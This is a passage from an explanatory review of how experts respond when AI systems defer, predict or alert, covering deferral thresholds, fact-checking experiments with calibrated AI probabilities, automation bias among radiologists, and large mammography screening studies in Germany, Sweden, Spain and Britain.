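The radiologist should therefore require less evidence than before to flag a case. Suppose a radiologist has d′ = 2 and c = 0, and that this threshold was right for the original mix of cases, so a miss is as bad as about 166 false alarms. When the odds of cancer rise 2.4 times, the best threshold falls by ln 2.4 ÷ 2 = 0.44. The radiologist then finds 53 of the 57 cancers instead of 48 but raises about 500 more false alarms. With each miss as bad as 166 false alarms, finding the five extra cancers outweighs the added false alarms.

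The right shift is probably smaller than 0.44, because the calculation treats the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. If both react to the same shadow, the radiologist has already taken much of the AI's evidence into account. If the AI's evidence adds nothing to what the radiologist already sees, there is no reason to move the threshold.

An expert could also take a deferral to mean that the AI looked and found nothing. A radiologist who made this mistake and applied the best threshold for the cleared scans, about +1.25, to the 4,000 deferred scans would find only 23 of the 57 cancers.

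An expert who is told that the AI has deferred may also conclude that the case is hard, and either look longer or settle for a guess. Or the expert may feel solely responsible for the answer. That could also lead to more effort, or it could shift the expert's decision threshold so that they more often make whichever error is easier to defend.

### Which inferences fit the results

The deferred pictures in the wildlife experiment were hard, and participants may have realized this and tried harder, which would explain their higher accuracy. The clinicians seemed to find cases slightly harder after a deferral, but their performance did not improve. They also showed little sign of extra effort. The median clinician took 20 minutes to complete the whole survey with deferral messages and 19 minutes with all the predictions shown, although the study did not time individual cases.

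A deferred case need not be hard for a person, however. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an AI to defer on images when it expected a person to do better. They asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or boat. One group judged randomly chosen images and was right 67.1% of the time. A second group judged images that the AI had deferred, without being told so, and was right 83.7% of the time, so the deferred images were unusually easy for people. A third group was told that the AI had deferred its images and was right 84.5% of the time, which was not a detectable improvement. With roughly 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 3.5 points that Bondi and colleagues found.

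People who infer that a deferred case is more likely to be positive are often right. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the condition of interest. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, those cases included 38% to 48% of the positive ones. If the test images had the same 3.2% rate, 12% to 16% of the deferred cases were positive.

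The clinicians made more misses, so they did not respond as if deferred conditions were more likely to be present. That belief would have lowered their thresholds, producing fewer misses and more false positives. They had no particular reason to believe it, since nobody had told them how common disease was among the deferred conditions. The wildlife results cannot show whether participants drew this inference, because a lower threshold might have raised or lowered accuracy depending on their initial threshold.

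A second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that people don't reliably work out the mix of cases in a deferred queue. In it, 226 online participants labeled galaxies as smooth or non-smooth in 150 images that a deferral method had passed on. They got no feedback and weren't told how many of each to expect. They correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when one in ten was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were. If they had adapted to the mix, they would have called more galaxies smooth when smooth ones were common, and these percentages would have risen instead of falling. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even split and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people leaned toward the common answer, so an expert with an unusual queue might shift either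 way.

Of the four inferences, "the AI found nothing" best fits the clinicians' behavior. Clinicians who drew it would raise their threshold and diagnose fewer patients, both sick and healthy, and diagnosis rates did fall in both groups. Jabbour and colleagues also raise this possibility. Their comprehension question explicitly ruled the inference out, but clinicians who answered correctly may have forgotten the answer several patients later. The effect was smaller among clinicians who had used such tools, which also fits this explanation.

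Another explanation doesn't require clinicians to infer anything about the AI. Only some of each patient's scores were missing. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia already has a reason for the patient's breathlessness, and may not look as hard for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues describe this as availability bias, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding all three scores for some patients, so that no score on the screen could draw attention away from the other diagnoses.

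None of the experiments asked people how responsible they felt. Hemmer and colleagues came closest by asking participants how confident they were in their ability to do the task. Confidence averaged 5.29 out of 7 among people who knew about the delegation and 5.37 among those who did not. But people can feel capable without feeling responsible, and participants in an online survey don't have to answer for their mistakes. Fear of blame for a missed pneumonia would presumably make clinicians treat more readily, but the clinicians treated less.

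### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy, which could rise even if people missed more animals, as long as false alarms fell by more. Jabbour and colleagues found their clearest effect in one type of error, while overall diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. If they had reported only accuracy, their study would look like weak evidence that deferral messages make no difference.

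The two baselines also differ. In the wildlife experiment, participants saw the pictures with no message in the same session as the others, after practising with the AI, and nobody had told them that the AI had deferred on every picture. They may have assumed that a picture with no message was routine and looked at it less carefully. If so, some of the 3.5 points came from worse judgments on the unmarked pictures, not better judgments on the marked ones. The experiment can show that the label matters once an AI is part of the work, but it can't show how participants would have judged the same pictures without AI.

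Jabbour and colleagues do have a true no-AI baseline, but it always came first. Misses rose by about the same amount whether clinicians later saw wrong predictions or deferral messages, which would also happen if clinicians simply became less inclined to treat as the survey went on. The match may be a coincidence, though, because wrong predictions can cause misses by themselves, since a low score for a disease that is present can lead a clinician to rule it out. Some evidence also weighs against a general drift. On the 107 predictions that every clinician saw, which were almost always right, misses in the deferral group fell from 15% to 11%, but correct predictions could have hidden a drift there. A clean test for drift would be to add a third group that judged all nine patients without AI.

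Differences in the tasks and the people may also matter. The participants judging photographs had no training beyond a few examples, and each photograph either contained an animal or didn't. The clinicians had a median of five years in practice, and they weighed three conditions that can occur together and compete as explanations. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would carry over to other data or to people with more expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts on the Serengeti pictures, which is too few to conclude much from. The deferral note helped both, although the effects of the four messages differed somewhat between them.

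Neither experiment shows what happens over months of use. Participants in one judged 80 pictures in less than half an hour, and those in the other judged six patients while using AI. They had no chance to learn from experience how often deferred cases turn out to be positive, or how often the AI is right when it answers.

### Related experiments from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly. The closest recent study examines how missing advice affects later decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. About half received advice on every decision. The rest were told that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two randomly chosen decisions they saw "No advice available." Everyone faced the same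 last two decisions and received sound advice on both.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted this later advice if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. The difference for the self-rated experts appeared only after the AI first stayed silent, so the instructions alone probably didn't cause it. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that an occasional pause keeps them willing to listen. The self-rated experts did report less mental strain when the AI sometimes stayed silent, though they rated it only after making their decisions.

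This experiment did not test whether people judged the decisions without advice differently, and its "experts" were members of the public who thought well of their own skills. But it bears on how designers model the expert. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose a method for choosing when to show people extra information, such as an AI's prediction. They train it on decisions that people made both with and without the information, which improves on using unassisted decisions alone. Yet their proofs assume that a person's decision on a case depends only on what that person sees for that case. If withholding advice on one decision changes how people treat advice on the next, the assumption fails, and the value of showing a prediction depends on how often the system has recently withheld one.

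## A fact-checking experiment that measured effort and reliance

A deferral system may work even if AI changes experts' judgments, as long as experts react to the same information in the same way under every policy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built a method on this condition in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026) and tested it on 3,501 people who checked facts online. They measured once how people respond to an AI's predictions, used that to forecast the accuracy of five policies, and then ran all five. The forecasts were close to the actual results, which is the strongest evidence so far that designers can measure how AI changes people's responses once and then rely on that measurement.

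### One curve for every policy

The method depends on a curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that the answer is "yes". The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements the AI rates at 70% are true. V(x) reflects how people respond to the number, so V(0.95) is lower if they search less carefully after seeing 95% or ignore the number.

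Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on x, the share of true statements among the cases that come with a given message, and not on anything else about the policy or its wording. Telling a person "These are the cases the AI was unsure about" is therefore equivalent to telling them "57%" if 57% of those cases are true. For cases the AI settles itself, accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The forecast for a policy is the average accuracy over all its cases.

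Suppose that an AI gives 15% of statements a 24% chance of being true, 35% of them a 57% chance and the other 50% an 81% chance. These shares are invented, but the measured values of V at the three probabilities are 73%, 64% and 79%. If people decide every case and see the AI's probability, the predicted accuracy is 0.15 × 73 + 0.35 × 64 + 0.50 × 79 = 72.9%. If the AI decides the statements at 24% and 81% by itself, it is right on 76% and 81% of them, respectively, and the predicted overall accuracy rises to 74.3%. If people decide every case and know only that 64% of all statements are true, the predicted accuracy is V(0.64), about 67%.

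The AI should decide a case alone whenever it would be right more often than V(x), the person's accuracy with its help. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would copy the AI whenever it was more likely to be right, so V would never fall below the AI's own accuracy and automation would not improve accuracy. Whether to show people the exact number depends on the shape of V. If V is convex (bends upward), more precise numbers raise average accuracy. If it bends downward somewhere, a vaguer message can work better there.

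### Two stages and five policies

Participants used a slider from 0 to 100% to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Of the statements, 65.4% were true. Participants could search the web and saw the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance at another $20. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access.

In a July 2024 experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right on 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right on statements it rated at 50%, but they would have done better to follow it on statements it rated below 33% or above 69%. The curve of their accuracy against the AI's probability was close to convex.

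Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered the second-stage policies before running that stage. That September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI below 33% and above 69%, people between | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
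| AI below 40% and above 67%, people between | Only that 57% of their statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five results fell within 1.6 points of the forecast. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its probability on the others lowered the result by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. V is nearly flat in that middle range, so seeing the exact probability adds little to what people find out for themselves. People in the "hidden" condition still saw one useful figure, the 57%. People who are told only that the AI has deferred, as the clinicians were, have to guess that figure.

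Some of these forecasts were easier than others. Under the two policies with automation, the AI settled more than half of the statements, and its accuracy on those was known in advance, so any error in predicting people's accuracy had less than half the weight in the total. The policy in the third row repeated the first stage, so its 1.2-point drop means that people's accuracy changed slightly between July and September, perhaps because the later group worked faster. The method also forecast a 6.2-point gain from showing the AI's probabilities when people decide everything, but the actual gain was 3.5 points.

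The three-level policy is a harder test, because the forecast can be checked group by group. For the statements labelled 24% and 81%, V forecast accuracies of 73% and 79%, and people's actual accuracies were 73% and 78%. Replaying the decisions people made without the AI's probabilities would have given 61% and 74%. For the uncertain middle group, V and replay both forecast 64%. These were also the statements people received in the second row of the table, so replay would have done well there too.

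Each participant worked under all five policies, so one policy might have affected behaviour under the next. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first policy each person worked under. Four of the five results changed by 0.3 points or less, and the result for the three-level policy rose by 1.8 points.

### When the same probability means different things

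The assumption fails if people and the AI draw on the same evidence. For example, a person who knows exactly what the AI knows could have very different accuracy on two groups of statements that are both labelled 50%. If the AI was undecided about every statement in a group, the person can only guess. If the AI was certain about each one, and half were true and half false, the person will get all of them right. In the experiment, the overlap was small. Among statements with the same true answer, people's unaided judgments and the AI's had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.20.

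Even this overlap probably explains the miss in the last row of the table. The group labelled 65% contained every statement, including many on which the AI was confident. Those were somewhat easier for people, so V was too pessimistic. A deferral policy usually gives people a narrower range of cases, all of them uncertain, so this effect matters less.

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy under which the AI may only approve statements. It marks a statement as true if it puts the probability of truth above 58%, and passes the rest to people without showing its probability. On the deferred statements, V forecasts that people will be right 65.3% of the time, while replaying the decisions they made without AI predictions gives 61.2%. The gap comes from people's beliefs about how many statements in their queue are true. They expected about 65% to be true when they made the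 recorded decisions. The deferred statements are true less often, and people who know this will rightly lean more towards "false". Replay leaves out this helpful response shift, so it underestimates their accuracy here.

Nobody ran this policy, so the 65.3% is a forecast from the theory under test. The forecast also depends on people knowing how often the cases deferred to them are positive. The participants who sorted galaxies without knowing this did not adapt to the rate in their own cases, so an office that wanted the extra four points would probably have to tell its experts the rate.

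### Effort, with fact-checkers and with recruiters

Fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated at 100% than on one it rated at 50%. In the second stage, showing the AI's probabilities cut the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45. The time fell by seven seconds for statements rated above 75% and by four seconds for those rated below 25%. For those in between, it fell by one second, which could be due to chance.

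People's reduced effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people's own evidence, without the AI's number, would have pointed to the right answer. That share fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements that the AI rated below 25% and hardly changed elsewhere. People therefore reduced their effort mainly on cases that a good policy would automate anyway.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that the effect can be much more harmful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at maths, as measured by a standard test. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and the recruiters knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent 9 to 10 seconds more, while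 those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those without AI, so the better AI reduced effort only compared with the weaker one.

The difference in accuracy is less certain. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% AI raised this by about two points and the 75% AI by about three, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The results don't show that a good AI is worse than none, as people sometimes claim. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right about 74% of the time, roughly ten points less than if they had simply copied it. Blind trust is a hard explanation to support, because they relied on the AI too little overall, though they may also have looked less carefully than they could have.

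If Dell'Acqua is right that people do better with less accurate advice, then V bends downward somewhere in his setting, and vaguer messages could help. The fact-checkers' curve showed no sign of such a bend.

### Two explanations for under-response

Fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence either because they trusted it too little or because they trusted themselves too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how good the fact-checkers' own evidence was, using the policy that hid all AI predictions. They then compared how fact-checkers combined that evidence with the AI's prediction to the best way of combining the two.

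Overconfidence explained most of the loss. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The raw answers also suggested overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true. The estimate assumes that the recorded measures of effort (time, clicks and use of outside sources) capture every way seeing the AI's number changed people's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this analysis.

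Professional radiologists under-responded to AI predictions for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, yet showing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened it when the AI was unsure. Radiologists took 4% longer with the AI, so there was no sign of reduced effort.

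Both studies can be summarised with the same formula, which works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no":

log-odds(final) = b × log-odds(AI) + c × log-odds(own evidence)

If the AI's evidence and the person's own are independent and half of all cases are positive, both should get a weight of 1. The estimated weights on the AI's evidence (b) and the person's own (c) were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for fact-checkers, and b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for radiologists. Suppose the AI puts the probability that a case is positive at 80%, and the person's own evidence puts it at 30%. Combining the two correctly gives about 63%, so the answer should be "yes". The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both groups would override the AI. Fact-checkers would do so because they give their own evidence too much weight, and radiologists because they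 give the AI's too little. Training people to give their own evidence less weight would therefore help fact-checkers but do little for radiologists.

The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they partly counted the same evidence twice. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use for the radiologists, this double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, while giving the advice too little weight can only make it less useful. They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Deferring uncertain cases without showing the AI's output therefore looks safe in both studies, since it made no detectable difference for fact-checkers and worked better for radiologists than showing the prediction.

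Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two studies that also differ in the task, the pay and how the researchers established the right answer.

### What paid amateurs can and cannot show about experts

The online experiment had thousands of participants, known answers and random assignment to policies, all of which are rare in hospital studies. It can show that the method works, at least in one setting where people do react to the AI. But its curve can't be assumed to apply to radiologists or fraud analysts, who may have a different V. They also often read the same image or file as the AI, so the assumption that only x matters is more doubtful for them.

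The experiment's conditions also made the assumption more likely to hold. Participants learned the right answer after every statement, got honest probabilities and finished in under an hour. Experts who rarely find out whether a case was positive may slowly come to trust the AI more or less, which would change V. Both kinds of mistake also carried the same penalty for participants, unlike in medicine. Agarwal and colleagues point out that V can represent goals other than accuracy, so a hospital could measure one curve for misses and another for false alarms. It would need to show its own experts the AI's probabilities on cases with known outcomes, but it wouldn't need to test every policy.

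### Replacing the AI with a 2026 model

Because V describes people, not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could forecast the effect of a better model without recruiting anyone. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. It was right on 86.4% of them, against 73.3% for GPT-4o. With the newer model, the best policy would defer 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and would beat full automation by about 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points below the model alone. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

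This forecast extends the assumption further than the experiment did. People could search the web in 2024 and GPT-4o could not, which is probably one reason they did better on the statements it was unsure about. They have less to add when the model has already searched, so even the 0.4 points may be too high. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also changed how long they worked depending on how accurate their AI was overall. If fact-checkers did the same, they might put less effort into even the few uncertain statements that a very good model still sent them, and a curve measured with GPT-4o would not show this.

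## Radiologists reading AI-sorted mammograms

Unlike the fact-checkers, radiologists in breast screening have years of training, read hundreds of mammograms a week and find out only much later, if at all, which cancers they missed. Four live studies in Germany, Sweden, Spain and Britain have together covered about 550,000 women whose mammograms went through AI. That is an unusually large amount of evidence, but it is hard to interpret because most of the studies changed several things at once.

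Fewer than one screened woman in a hundred has cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes three ways of adding AI. It can replace one of the two readers, sort the exams into groups that get different numbers of readers, or mark suspicious spots while the radiologists read as usual. The German study PRAIM, the Swedish trial MASAI and the trial in Córdoba, Spain, all combine sorting with some kind of marking.

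| Programme | Low AI score | High AI score | What the radiologist sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers | Two readers | A "normal" tag before reading, and an alert after passing a highly suspicious exam |
| MASAI, Sweden | One reader | Two readers | The risk score before reading, and marks on suspicious spots after a first look |
| Córdoba, Spain | No reader | Two readers | AI support on every exam that still needs reading |

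Only the Spanish programme has a deferral policy in the strict sense, since the AI's answer stands on the exams that nobody reads.

### The "normal" tag in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study in which 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women at 12 sites. PRAIM used the same software that Leibig and colleagues had evaluated by replaying past exams, and its team includes staff of Vara, which makes the software. The software tagged 56.7% of exams "normal" in the worklist, but radiologists still read them. In the replay, the software had decided the clearly normal exams by itself.

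In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams the AI tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged exams and 99 seconds on those that set off an alert. These times don't show whether the tag itself made reading faster, because the study could measure time only in the viewer that came with the AI, and the exams tagged normal are also the easiest to read. In Norway, where radiologists read without AI in 2024, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median of 25 seconds. The German medians for tagged and untagged exams fall on either side of that figure, which is roughly what one would expect if the tag did nothing except label the easy exams.

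A reader study gives better evidence that low AI scores speed radiologists up. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, radiologists read the same tomosynthesis exams (X-rays taken in layers) with and without AI. Average reading time fell from 41 seconds without AI to 36 with it. Among radiologists who also used the newer navigation tools, it fell by about 30% on the exams with the lowest scores, where only the AI's score was new.

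The German radiologists could choose, exam by exam, whether to report in the AI viewer or in their usual software, and they could already see the tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read all the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched software for the rest, which nobody had planned for. They switched because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, which helps with doubtful cases, and because marks made in one program did not display properly in another at the consensus meeting.

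Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behaviour bias". It left more of the cancers in the group read without AI, so they had to replace their original analysis with one that weighted the exams. They estimated each exam's chance of going through the AI viewer from which pair of radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal, and gave the most weight to exams with a chance near 50%. After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

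### Did the tag make radiologists less careful?

Every exam in PRAIM got an AI score, including those read in the ordinary software, so tagged exams in the two groups can be compared. The rates below are unweighted and calculated from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues published.

| Exams tagged "normal" | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
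| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 (20 cancers) | 2.3 (25 cancers) |

Radiologists sent slightly more of the tagged exams to consensus. If the tag had raised their thresholds for referral, they should have sent fewer. The raw counts therefore don't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. The lower number of cancers is more worrying. Radiologists who referred as many women and found fewer cancers would seem to have become worse at choosing whom to refer, as one would expect if they looked less carefully.

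This difference is weak evidence for several reasons. With only 45 cancers, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if there were no real difference. Radiologists in the no-AI group could have seen the tag in the worklist before they switched software, and for more than half of the exams in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate exams read with the tag visible from exams read without it. If a radiologist opened a tagged exam, noticed something odd and switched to the software with better zoom, a cancer in that exam would also have moved out of the AI group. Differences between sites can be large too. Before weighting, the recall rate for all exams was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, and weighting reversed that gap.

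Even if the difference is real and entirely due to the tag, the loss is small compared with the number of extra cancers found because of the alerts. At the no-AI rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers among the tagged exams in the AI group instead of 20, a loss of 16.

### Alerts after the first reading

Vara calls its alert the safety net. It appears only when the software scores an exam as highly suspicious and the radiologist has already judged it normal. The system that Leibig and colleagues evaluated worked the same way. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert, which marks the suspicious region.

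In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored high enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists initially judged 2,233 of these exams normal and so saw the alert, which they accepted in 1,077 cases (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the total weighted gain from AI was 1.0 per 1,000, so on these figures the alerts account for most of the gain.

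Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong. Another radiologist read each exam independently and may have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists who know that an alert will follow may also call doubtful exams normal more readily, in which case some of the cancers caught after an alert are ones they would have found without it. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up.

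A British study rules out the possibility that radiologists relaxed because they expected an alert on their own reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area and released its opinion only after the two readers had made their final decision. The AI flagged 1,345 women for recall whom the readers had passed. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, or 1.0 per 1,000 women screened, the same as the German gain. A late flag can therefore produce a gain of this size even when it can't have influenced the first reading. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may still have read more carefully because they knew about the study.

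Radiologists in Aberdeen recalled only 4% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 24% of the German alerts. The Aberdeen software flagged far more exams, and radiologists decided within 30 seconds on 63% of those extra reviews. Their most common reason for not recalling a woman was that the spot looked the same on an earlier mammogram. This scepticism seems sensible because the flags are usually wrong, but the radiologists may have dismissed some cancers along with the scars and calcified arteries.

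### Reader studies with right and wrong advice

Reader studies can show how a radiologist would have judged the same exam without AI, which live screening can't. But the setting is artificial, with many more cancers than usual.

In 2025, Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center led an experiment that recorded the eye movements of twelve radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI scores for suspicious regions. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes the experiment in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

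| Average | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly passed | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered by the eyes | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists using AI searched less of the breast and spent longer on the part that mattered. It counted an area as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a point where the eyes rested. Discrimination improved, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97, but the changes in detection rate, specificity and reading time could each be due to chance. Applying the standard formulas to the averages gives a rise in d′, which measures discrimination, from about 2.1 to 2.5, and almost no change in c, which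 measures the decision threshold. The improvement therefore came from the AI's information, not from a shift in thresholds. The AI alone outperformed the readers who used it, so they could have done better still.

Using AI to narrow a radiologist's search helps as long as the AI points to the right place. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* quotes Gommers as saying that low scores probably reassured radiologists and that high scores prompted a second look. A mistakenly low score could therefore reassure a radiologist about a mammogram that needs a closer look.

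In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately filled the set with the AI's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. With AI, the median detection rate on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. On the false flags, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly passed) rose from 21% to 39%.

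The large fall in detection is hard to explain because specificity rose. Radiologists who followed the AI's flags would have recalled more of the wrongly flagged women, but these readers recalled fewer. The marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a healthy woman's mammogram had three marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her without AI, but only two did with it.

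Readers may also have raised their threshold for calling a case suspicious by the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. The design can't rule this out, because the AI round always came second and no group read twice without AI. Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians has the same weakness. Readers' eye movements barely changed, so a higher threshold or reliance on the absence of an AI flag seems more likely than a sharp drop in effort. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false flags, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without.

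The 32-point fall in detection was measured on cancers the AI missed, so overall detection in screening would not fall by that much. The researchers deliberately chose a set of 40 cancers of which the AI had missed 14. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, the same effect would lower overall detection by about three points, and the cancers that the AI helps radiologists find could easily make up for that. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI, however experienced they were with mammograms.

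Other studies point the same way on wrong advice. In Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in about a third of cases, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports. An experiment that Imaging Technology News (2023) covered found that wrong advice impaired readers at every level of experience. After a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of the two readers, the researchers worried that radiologists agreed with the software too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

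Long before AI sorting, radiologists used conventional computer-aided detection, which put marks on mammograms without deep learning. An American-led evaluation by Fenton and colleagues found that clinics detected 34% more in situ cancers (tumours that have not spread into surrounding tissue) after introducing it, though that rise could be due to chance, and found no increase in invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and researchers concluded that screening programmes could not justify using it. These results are a poor guide to today's software, which is much more accurate.

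### Thresholds in the Swedish trial

MASAI is the only large randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with full results. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious spots after first looking at the exam without them. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group.

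Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to change how radiologists judged exams. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an exam was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. In effect, they expected radiologists to use a separate threshold for each score, as in the contingent criterion model. Risk varied widely by score. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 exams with a score of 10, and about one for every 5,000 exams with scores of 1 to 7.

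Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

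By the standard formulas, the workflow with AI had a d′ of about 3.0, compared with about 2.8 for ordinary double reading, so the workflow as a whole was better at telling women with cancer from healthy ones. A general lowering of the recall threshold can't explain this gain, because at the old d′, a detection rate of 80.5% would have meant false alarms for about 2.6% of healthy women instead of 1.5%. The gain could come from the marks, from the sorting, or from radiologists shifting their thresholds in opposite directions for high and low scores, as Lång and colleagues hoped.

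Part of the shift came from the protocol, which instructed radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 exams carried this flag. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer, more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group. They did not recall the other 301, so they did not treat the flag as an order to recall.

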